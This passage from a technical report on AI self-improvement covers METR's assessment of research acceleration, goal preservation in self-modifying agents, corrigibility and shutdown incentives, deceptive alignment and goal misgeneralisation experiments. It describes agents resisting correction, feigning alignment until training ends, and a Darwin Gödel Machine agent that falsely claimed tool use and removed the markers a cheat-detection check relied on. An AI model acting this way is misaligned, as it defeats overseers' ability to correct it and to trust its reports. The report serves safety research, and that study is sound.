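Good's argument requires compounding, in which the rate of progress keeps rising as the models improve. A doubled pace could instead come from a single large boost that AI gave to research. If a laboratory's models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 28, the pace may stay at 28. METR also measured a company whose compute was still growing, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the outside inputs stayed fixed.

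Staff surveys make the feedback look much stronger. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if research effort had risen as much as individual productivity and the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5.

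That second condition is doubtful. A twelvefold gain for individuals alongside a roughly twofold gain in overall pace suggests that people overestimate their gains, that other steps hold research back, or both. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and considered its staff survey weak evidence because of the small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that found AI had made software engineers less productive.

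### Easy gains and fixed parts

Even a very capable AI researcher may face diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite an "apple-picking" model of AI research, in which agents quickly find the easiest improvements and are left with harder ones. Some kinds of improvement also have a ceiling. If a piece of code uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no researcher, however intelligent, can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

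AI will probably help with some parts of model development more than others, which creates another limit. Suppose training has two steps that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that step 10 times as efficient would cut total compute to 55% of the original, a 1.8-fold gain in overall efficiency. Even if that step needed no compute, the gain would be only 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the unimproved part dominates. OpenAI's uneven success rates suggest that this could happen, but the tasks that AI does poorly may change as models improve.

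### Compute, data and the outside world

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

If AI supplied ten times as much research labour without any more compute for experiments, the effect would depend on how well labour can replace compute. With the two weighted equally and each starting at 1, research effort rises to 5.5 if they are perfect substitutes and to 3.2 if effort is the square root of their product. It doesn't rise at all if every unit of labour needs a fixed amount of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines which case is closest to reality, but Cunningham and colleagues describe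 its findings as inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

with $T$ for training compute. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further has no effect until someone buys more compute. The real relationship is probably less abrupt, but they consider it well established that past algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. That also makes cheap, small experiments a less reliable test of ideas for large models.

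More capable AI can bring in revenue that helps pay for the missing compute. This could strengthen the feedback, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the one through algorithms. Local opposition to data centres may slow it further. In the first three months of 2026, such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

Compute doesn't supply every kind of experience. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that a system needs a source of problems to become good at solving them, and that only slow interaction with the real world provides one. The second claim seems too strong for mathematics and programming, where systems can write new problems and check the answers automatically. It is more persuasive for tasks without a reliable check, where errors in the labels a system makes for itself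 can grow with each round. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and slower progress elsewhere.

None of these limits clearly rules out rapid acceleration. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists behind the model say that the evidence for any single limit is not overwhelming. In its later assessment of Anthropic, METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

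Experts were similarly undecided before that assessment. In a 2025 survey, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, a weaker claim than saying it probably would, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). When METR asked for probabilities in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines better algorithms with more computing power, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median of 8%.

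### From a laboratory to a single agent

Evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI does little to show whether a single agent that changes its own learning will accelerate. A laboratory can hire people, buy chips, collect data and abandon a bad direction, whereas a self-modifying agent usually has a fixed budget, fixed tasks and an evaluator that it can't change. A laboratory could therefore accelerate even if each of its agents soon stopped improving, because people would keep supplying new tasks and better tests. Conversely, an agent that gets steadily better at rewriting its prompts may have little effect on a laboratory that is waiting for experiments to finish.

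However, single agents are easier to study than a company because researchers can run a crossed test on them many times. Nobody can rerun Anthropic's last year without AI, so METR had to infer AI's contribution from trends and interviews.

In an experiment from November 2026, an agent came unusually close to changing its own learning directly. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, practice mathematics problems with graded answers, and a workspace without training tools. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised accuracy on held-out problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

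Each session began with the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another and the experiment provides no estimate of $r$. Estimating $r$ would require starting each session from the model the previous session produced, with the same budget every time. It would also require a crossed test of the edited and original models, since a model that is better at mathematics is not necessarily better at editing weights.

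## Whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals

An agent that can edit its own weights or code could also change its goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including one to preserve their goals, unless their designers counteract them. An agent is more likely to achieve its current goal if its later versions also pursue it, so it has a reason to keep that goal unchanged.

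### The argument and its premises

The argument assumes four things about the agent:

1. It compares possible futures and reliably chooses the actions that lead to the best one.
2. It foresees how a change to its goal would change its later behaviour.
3. It judges those futures by the goal it has now.
4. Its later versions will achieve more of the present goal if they still pursue it.

An agent that meets all four conditions will refuse to change its goal, but each condition can fail. No real agent always chooses the best action, and some systems don't compare futures at all. An agent may treat itself as separate from the world it acts on, and so overlook how editing itself would change its later behaviour. It may also judge the future by how satisfied its later self will be.

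Even the fourth condition has exceptions, because people may respond to an agent's goals. For example, an agent wants to raise money for a charity and expects to raise half a million pounds. A donor who can read its code offers the charity a million pounds if the agent stops caring about charity. The agent should accept if it judges the offer by its present goal.

### Three ways to value a changed future

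*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument. Its agent has a utility function $u$, which scores each step between 0 and 1 based on everything that has happened so far. At step $t$, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function $u_{t+1}$ it will have at the next step. It can keep its goal by choosing $u_{t+1} = u_t$.

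The agent then needs a way to value a future in which its goal may change. Everitt and colleagues compare three:

$$\text{Hedonistic: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Ignorant: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Realistic: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t,\pi_{t+1},\dots}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, and the subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ shows which policy the agent expects to follow. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goal it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present goal but assumes it will keep following its present policy $\pi$ whatever it edits. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but accounts for how an edit will change the policy it follows.

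Suppose an agent has ten steps left and doesn't discount future rewards. If it keeps its goal, it earns 0.6 a step. Before the first step, it can switch to a goal that is always satisfied. Its behaviour would then score 1 a step by the new goal and 0.1 by the old one.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
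| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent switches because it expects a score of 10, although the result is worth only 1 by its original goal. The ignorant agent expects to act as before even if it switches, so both options look equally good to it. If it happens to switch, it also ends up with 1. A discount factor of 0.9 would multiply every value in the table by about 0.65 and leave the choices the same.

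After switching goals, a hedonistic agent may have no aim left except to keep running, which could make it hard to stop. It may equally be indifferent to being shut down. Everitt and colleagues warn that designs which maximise momentary utility at every step, as in reinforcement learning, give agents an incentive to switch goals in this way.

Their main theorem shows that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will be equally good by the original goal, at least in the situations the agent reaches. The agent may still make harmless edits, such as speeding up its code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already concluded that an agent would not change its utility function, but it assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers modifications that bring neither gain nor loss. It assumes that what the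 agent observes doesn't depend on its self-modifications, so it doesn't apply to cases like the donor's offer.

The theorem applies to the goal as written, which may not be what the designer intended. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A realistic agent would not make this change, because its later self would then have no reason to win. But the theorem doesn't rule out the agent hacking the chess program to report false wins, since its goal is to receive reward and false wins would earn it reward.

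Goal preservation can also interfere with learning. If designers let the utility function change as the agent learns what people value, a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also modify itself to stop exploring if trying new actions lowers its expected utility.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem assumes an agent that always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if its first choice, which includes the policy it will follow next, can fall short of the best available value by a small amount $\epsilon$. They find that the expected loss, measured at step $t$, can be as large as

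$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most that any agent could earn from then on. The first term follows from discounting, because a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The agent can accept that loss at step 1 as long as $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ is no more than $\epsilon$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the possible loss is 0.26 at step 10 and 2.1 at step 30. By step 45 it reaches 10, which is the most the agent could earn. An agent could therefore adopt a policy that fails completely from step 45 onwards, and the loss measured from step 1 would be less than 0.1. An agent that can't modify itself keeps its original policy, so if that policy is within 0.1 of the best available value in every situation, the agent's loss never exceeds 0.1 at any step.

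The loss is negligible if only discounted value matters, but serious if the designers care about the long run and added the discount factor only to make planning easier.

Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at each step, its loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, however long it runs. With an error of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. The error doesn't grow because the agent never accepts an edit that scores worse under its almost correct utility function. Tětek and colleagues show that the same holds for inaccurate beliefs and for a wrong discount factor.

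These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this way. Their agent can make any edit at any time, and nobody corrects it. They also use lost value as a stand-in for misalignment, although an agent can lose value through incompetence while its goal stays the same.

### Trusting a successor that reasons equally well

A realistic agent has to predict what its edits will do, which is difficult if they make it more intelligent. If it could predict every action of a smarter successor, it would have little need for one. Fallenstein and Soares studied how an agent could reason reliably about such successors in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). An Alignment Forum article, *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers had good grounds to believe that it would try to win because they understood how it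 searched through possible games.

This kind of general trust is hard to justify for an agent that acts only on formal proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013:

1. The agent reasons in a formal system $T$, a set of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic. It takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe.
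2. It designs a successor that follows the same rule in the same system but finds proofs faster.
3. Before it switches the successor on, it must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can't list those actions in advance. It knows only that the successor will have proved each of them safe.
4. It therefore needs a general principle: if $T$ proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
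5. Löb's theorem says that if $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $X$, then $X$ is true", then $T$ can already prove $X$.

If the agent could prove the principle for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. A trustworthy system therefore can't prove the principle in general. In the special case where $X$ is a contradiction such as $0 = 1$, the principle amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

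The agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. One can build a stronger system by adding to a weaker one the axiom that whatever the weaker one proves is true. An agent with ten such layers could approve a chain of ten successors, each with one layer fewer than the one before, but the final successor could not approve another, which makes this a poor basis for unlimited self-improvement.

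The obstacle disappears if the agent checks each proof individually, because it then doesn't have to assume that everything $T$ proves is true. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifications should carry proofs, so that engineers can prove properties of a system that changes itself. But something has to check those proofs, and if the system can replace the checker, the same question of trust arises. The Gödel machine would face the obstacle if its justification for a rewrite relied on the new version's proofs being sound, while agents that rely on tests avoid the obstacle.

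### Useful changes that undermine learning

An agent could also keep its goal but lose the ability to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (originally *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that expand the range of patterns they can represent. An expansion may improve an agent's score on the data it has but leave it with too little data to choose reliably among the patterns it can now represent.

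Their theorem uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of data points that the family can label in every possible way. Let $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$ contain every classifier that the agent could reach through its self-modifications. Then

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}} \text{ is learnable} \iff \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K \text{ for some finite } K$$

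"Learnable" means that some fixed number of examples, from any distribution, is enough to find with high probability a classifier nearly as good as the best in the family.

Suppose an agent labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree $d$ have a VC dimension of $d+1$, so with 20 examples a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, even random ones. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the agent will label the next example correctly. If the agent keeps raising the degree whenever this improves its score, no fixed amount of data can guarantee that it will generalize to new examples.

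The theorem assumes that examples come independently from one fixed distribution, that errors are bounded, and that the agent changes one aspect of itself at a time. It accounts for the number of examples but not computing time. The agent makes an edit only if it can prove that the edit will raise its utility immediately. Reinforcement learning breaks the first assumption, because changing the policy also changes the data.

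Wang and colleagues construct a case in which useful edits destroy learning by assuming that the agent can always add flexibility without fitting its data any worse, and that its utility function rewards flexibility for its own sake. The theorem doesn't show that useful edits usually have this effect. An agent that loses the guarantee may also still learn well in practice. Large neural networks, for example, often generalise well even though they are flexible enough to fit random labels.

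Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if the new classifier stays within a family of limited VC dimension, chosen in advance, and reduces the error on separate validation data by at least $2\epsilon_V + \tau$. The term $\epsilon_V$ allows for sampling error, and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth having. With $\epsilon_V = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the validation error must fall by at least 0.05, and each accepted edit reduces the true error by at least 0.01 with high probability. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best possible is 0.20, the agent can make at most ten such edits.

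The guarantee fails if the agent can weaken the tests. Wang and colleagues say that the tests must stay fixed, or that any change to them must preserve the same limit, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to enforce this.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to human oversight. It argues that corrections are also data an agent has to generalise from, so an agent that no longer meets the conditions for learning might accept every correction and still fail to apply it in new situations. This is a position paper, and its argument relies on the theorem's assumptions.

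### Resistance to correction

Protecting a goal becomes a problem when the goal is wrong. Suppose the designers in the ten-step example realise they chose the wrong goal and want to replace it. The correction would reduce the agent's value from 6 to 1 under the old goal, so a realistic agent would give up as much as 5 to prevent it. Telling the agent that its designers meant something else wouldn't help, because it judges the correction by the goal it has.

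In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also repair or report broken safety measures, and ensure that programmers can still correct it after it modifies itself or builds new agents.

"Corrigibility" rejects two simple ways to make an agent accept correction. A penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the penalty doesn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't protect against a mistake in how it learns the goal. For example, an agent that has to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" might find out which drugs satisfy them most, and then resist attempts to stop it from drugging everyone.

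A more promising idea is utility indifference, which compensates the agent for being shut down. Write $U_N$ for the agent's normal utility and $U_S$ for a utility function that rewards safe shutdown. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives $U_S + f$, where

$$f = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

If carrying on is worth 6 and shutting down is worth 1, then $f = 5$ raises the value of shutting down to 6, and the agent no longer gains by preventing it. A fixed reward of 9 for shutting down would also remove the incentive to prevent shutdown, but it would give the agent a reason to get the button pressed.

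Soares and colleagues identify two flaws in this solution, one of which concerns self-modification. Suppose that an agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and that making the machines respond to the shutdown button would reduce its normal utility by 0.01. Without this feature, a later shutdown would go badly, but $f$ would rise to compensate, so the agent always leaves the feature out. Likewise, it has no reason to give up even a tiny amount of utility to keep its own shutdown mechanism working when it rewrites its code.

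The other flaw is that the agent plans as though nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss gives a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, an average of 5. The agent can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the formula assigns building the arm a value of 10, and the agent builds it.

Soares and colleagues conclude that there is no satisfactory solution yet and that a solution may require abandoning utility maximisation. One alternative is to train agents to prefer one future over another only when they run for the same length of time in both. Such an agent would have no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown. Researchers have yet to show that training can reliably produce these preferences and preserve them through self-modification.

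A more practical reply is that an agent with a reason to resist correction may have no good way to do so. In the ten-step example, a 10% chance of blocking the correction is worth 0.5, so the agent would accept the correction if trying to block it meant giving up more than that. This offers some protection while agents have few options. But the agent would cooperate only because resistance is unlikely to succeed, so it might stop cooperating as it becomes more capable. Soares and colleagues would prefer an agent that has no incentive to resist.

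### Trained networks

Most of these results describe an agent that has an explicit utility function and chooses actions by calculating their consequences. A trained network may lack a utility function and choose actions without this calculation. In reinforcement learning, reward shapes the weights, but the resulting policy may only map observations to actions, without evaluating what goals its later versions will have. Omohundro's claim about advanced systems "of any design" therefore covers more systems than the theorems do. Training might still produce something that functions as a goal.

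Everitt and colleagues also use "self-modification" more narrowly than this report does. They exclude ordinary learning algorithms because such an algorithm, including its updates, is a single fixed rule for choosing actions from experience. By the same reasoning, MAML's inner loop changes an agent's weights without modifying the agent. Gradient descent applies each update whether or not the current policy would choose it, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a network's goals will survive further training.

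Agents that edit their own code, such as hyperagents, come closer to the model. But an external evaluator scores them, so a change of goal that raised the score could spread even if the agent would have rejected it under its earlier goal.

Tětek and colleagues' bound requires only that the agent's first choice be within $\epsilon$ of the best. Even that is hard to verify for a large network, because the value of the first choice depends on everything the agent does afterwards. The Löbian obstacle applies only to agents that rely on proofs, but any agent has difficulty predicting a more intelligent successor.

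The learnability theorem needs the least adaptation because it depends on which functions a system can reach, not on whether the system has a goal. A standard network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, so it can't cross the boundary by changing only its weights. An agent that can keep adding layers, memory or tools might cross it.

The argument about correction can also apply to agents whose goals nobody wrote down. A network that plans ahead and consistently steers towards some outcome may have the same reason to avoid correction as an agent with an explicit utility function. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network behaves this way.

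## How a learned learner can go wrong, and what limits it

MAML's inner loop is gradient descent on the task's actual reward, so the designer chooses the goal of adaptation. In a memory-based agent such as RL², the reward is only one of the network's inputs. The outer loop favours networks that use this input well on the training tasks, but nothing guarantees that the network's own learning procedure will optimise reward on a different kind of task.

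### Inner goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, and the network it trains may be one too, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, which may not be the reward. Getting the two to match is the problem of inner alignment. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a reward that matches what the designers want.

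One example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward in these mazes, so the agent could learn either goal. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, an agent that learned to go to red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong objects.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of when a network will do its own searching. Suppose that the environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and that training can apply a total amount $P$ of optimisation. Building a network that can do an amount $x$ of its own search costs $f(x)$. The outer loop has to divide the remainder among all the situations, whereas the network can direct its whole search at the one it is in. The best choice is

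$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

With invented values of $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$, the best $x$ is 1 for two situations and 5 for ten. For twenty or more, it is 10, which uses the whole budget. More varied training therefore favours networks that do their own searching. The model makes assumptions that Hubinger and colleagues themselves call questionable, and it doesn't predict what such a network will search for. But meta-training deliberately uses varied tasks, and they considered RL² and the similar agent from Jane Wang's group the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimisers. They were also certain that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous ones.

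Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment. Suppose a network has a goal of its own, expects training to change that goal if it acts on it, and expects training to end at some point. It would then achieve more of its goal by behaving as the outer loop rewards until training can no longer change the goal. This is the same argument as the one for goal preservation, applied to a goal that nobody chose. Hubinger and colleagues describe their analysis of how deceptive alignment might arise as speculative.

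A network that could carry information from one episode to the next might work out which behavior training rewards before training had corrected its goal. Hubinger and colleagues called that kind of long-term memory completely hypothetical, but agents that keep notes from one attempt to the next are now common. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a longer run, or a larger store of memories, departs from training conditions. Testing an agent with an empty memory is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave after months of use.

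### Evidence from misplaced coins and bad guides

Good experimental evidence supports a weaker claim, that agents can skilfully pursue the wrong goal after training with the right reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards it only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

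In another game, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, which requires keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. When the ratio was reversed, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though it had no use for the extra ones, because it had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

These agents did not adapt at test time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode, and during training it could learn the order by following an expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent received a negative reward for each mistake and could observe its rewards, but it kept following the anti-expert. An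 agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made its score worse.

Shah and colleagues found a milder case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, when it was learning from examples in its context. They showed it ten dialogues in which it had to evaluate an arithmetic expression with two unknown values and ask the user for each of them. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when there were none, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. The ten examples fitted both "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first", and the model followed the second rule.

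The length of training episodes can have a similar effect. In a grid world with apples to collect and monsters to avoid, Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. In 200-step episodes, it kept favoring shields over apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't make this mistake. An agent meant to run for a long time therefore needs some long episodes in training.

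### Does fast adaptation need an inner goal?

A learner can seem to be pursuing a goal as it adapts when it is only updating its beliefs. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes memory-based meta-learning as a way to train a network to do Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible task and revises them as evidence comes in. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this idea on prediction and bandit problems in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). Their meta-trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal agents, which make the best possible use of the evidence for a given task distribution. The two kinds of agent also had similar internal computations, in that each could approximately simulate the other.

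On this account, an agent that tries arm A, gets nothing and switches to arm B has only learned which task it is in. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* says that a bandit algorithm that updates its estimates this way is probably benign, which seems right for bandits. Good adaptation by itself is therefore little evidence of an inner goal. Mikulik and colleagues' results make the simpler explanation more plausible for small problems, but they don't settle what a large network does on tasks that require long plans.

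Even on the Bayesian account, an agent can be optimal for its training distribution and badly wrong outside it. Suppose the sphere-visiting agent had learned to give a misleading partner a probability of zero. Bayesian updating could never raise that probability, however many negative rewards the agent received. If the agent instead started with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each negative reward were ten times as likely with a misleading partner, three negative rewards would bring the odds to about even. This is only one possible explanation of the agent's behaviour, but it suggests why a few unusual training cases can make a large difference.

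The Alignment Forum post *Malign generalization without internal search* argues that an agent can behave harmfully without an inner search. The agent may have habits that together serve the intended goal in training and a different one elsewhere. For this reason, Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour and don't require the model to represent a goal internally. Under their definition, the model must still be able to do the intended task in the new setting but competently do something else instead.

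The inner goal would make misbehaviour more persistent. An agent with bad habits may stop being competent when conditions change further, whereas one that plans towards an outcome can find new ways to reach it, including ways around a safeguard. The experiments above show competent misbehaviour but give no direct evidence of such planning.

### Finding the cases that tell two goals apart

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. That works if someone has already noticed the ambiguity. A more general method would find such levels automatically.

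Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use regret for this, as PAIRED does. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training levels. If returns are between 0 and 1, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that gets to within 0.01 of the best possible average may stop there. If the cheese is always elsewhere after deployment, the same policy may earn nothing. An adversary seeking high regret would choose only the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and the policy's loss would then be too large for training to stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\epsilon$ of the best return under any new mix of the levels that the adversary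 could have chosen.

Practical methods only approximate this ideal. The researchers built three maze games and varied the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the wrong one. With ordinary random sampling, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games until the share reached about 10%, and in the third until it reached about 1%. In the corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the true goal at 1%. When the most flexible of these methods could calculate the best possible return exactly, its agents learned the true goal in every game at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%.

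That calculation is rarely possible outside such simple games. When the same method used an estimate based on the best return achieved so far, it did worse than random sampling in the game with keys and chests. Agents seldom achieved a high return there by luck, so the estimate greatly understated their regret. The method also depends on the training system being able to generate the revealing levels and on the reward being correct in them. It can't help with situations that neither people nor the generator included.

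### Changing the situation instead of doing the task

An outer loop can also cause trouble by optimising better than its designers intended. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing the users so that they become easier to predict. An algorithm that considers only the current prediction cannot learn the second strategy, but an outer loop that compares results over a longer period may find it.

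One of two minimal tests for this has a system predict two random numbers that both average zero. If the system doesn't try to influence the numbers, its best prediction is 0 for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for the first number removes all variation from the second at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for each gives an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just above 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the 1 that the second contributes, so the system can lower its total error to about 1.25 by making the second number easier to predict.

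The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but an agent that always defects gets −½ per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only its immediate reward and therefore defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the agent has learned to give up immediate reward to influence its future situation.

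Simple learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. When population-based training was added as an outer loop, the learners often failed if the population was large. This method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The reward or loss function and the inner loop stayed the same, so adding meta-learning was enough to change what the system learned to do.

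One cause is that the outer loop judges its learners over a longer time span. With REINFORCE as the outer loop, agents failed the prisoner's dilemma test only when the outer loop added up rewards over more than one step. Population-based training produced failures even when it used the reward from a single step, probably because an agent's present policy is correlated with its past one. An agent that usually cooperates has probably just done so and earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −½, so selection favours the cooperator. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs, even though it has no outer loop.

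Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it doesn't benefit from its own investment. A defector that follows a cooperator into a copy earns ½, while a cooperator that follows a defector earns −1, so the outer loop now selects defectors. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without meta-learning, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

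The remedy did not work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article increased users' interest in similar articles and affected how often different types of user came back. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused larger shifts than equally accurate ones trained without it.

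Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that recommendations would change users, so it can't show how common the problem is in practice. They also chose an unusually powerful outer loop, because population-based training copies whole sets of parameters and can select directly for those that shift the situation. They did not test MAML, but its policy-gradient version has a similar weakness. Its data term credits early actions for high later returns whether those actions revealed something about the task or made the later episodes easier. Actions can make later episodes easier only if the environment doesn't reset completely between episodes, as with a real user or a shared computer.

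### Exploiting the evaluator

An improvement loop keeps changes that score well on its evaluator, so a change that raises the score without improving the agent can spread as easily as a real improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, agents claimed to have used tools, such as test programs, when they had not. Its developers wrote a check to detect these false claims, but one version of the agent scored well by removing the markers the check relied on, without solving the problem.

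This can happen without any agent trying to cheat. If each proposed edit has a 2% chance of accidentally exploiting a flaw in the test, a search over 100 edits has an 87% chance of producing at least one that does. Selection then favours that edit if exploiting the flaw earns more points than honest improvements.

The evaluator needs independent evidence of what the agent did, such as a log kept by the computer on which the agent runs. Keeping the evaluator's code where the agent cannot edit it wouldn't have been enough in the Darwin Gödel Machine's case, because the agent also controlled the record used for the check.

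AIDE² uses hidden tests to help detect code that an agent has tailored to the visible ones. The agent can't tailor its code to answers it has never seen, so a gap between its visible and hidden scores suggests this problem. But comparing the scores won't reveal a flaw that both sets of tests miss, such as a program that produces the right output in an unsafe way.

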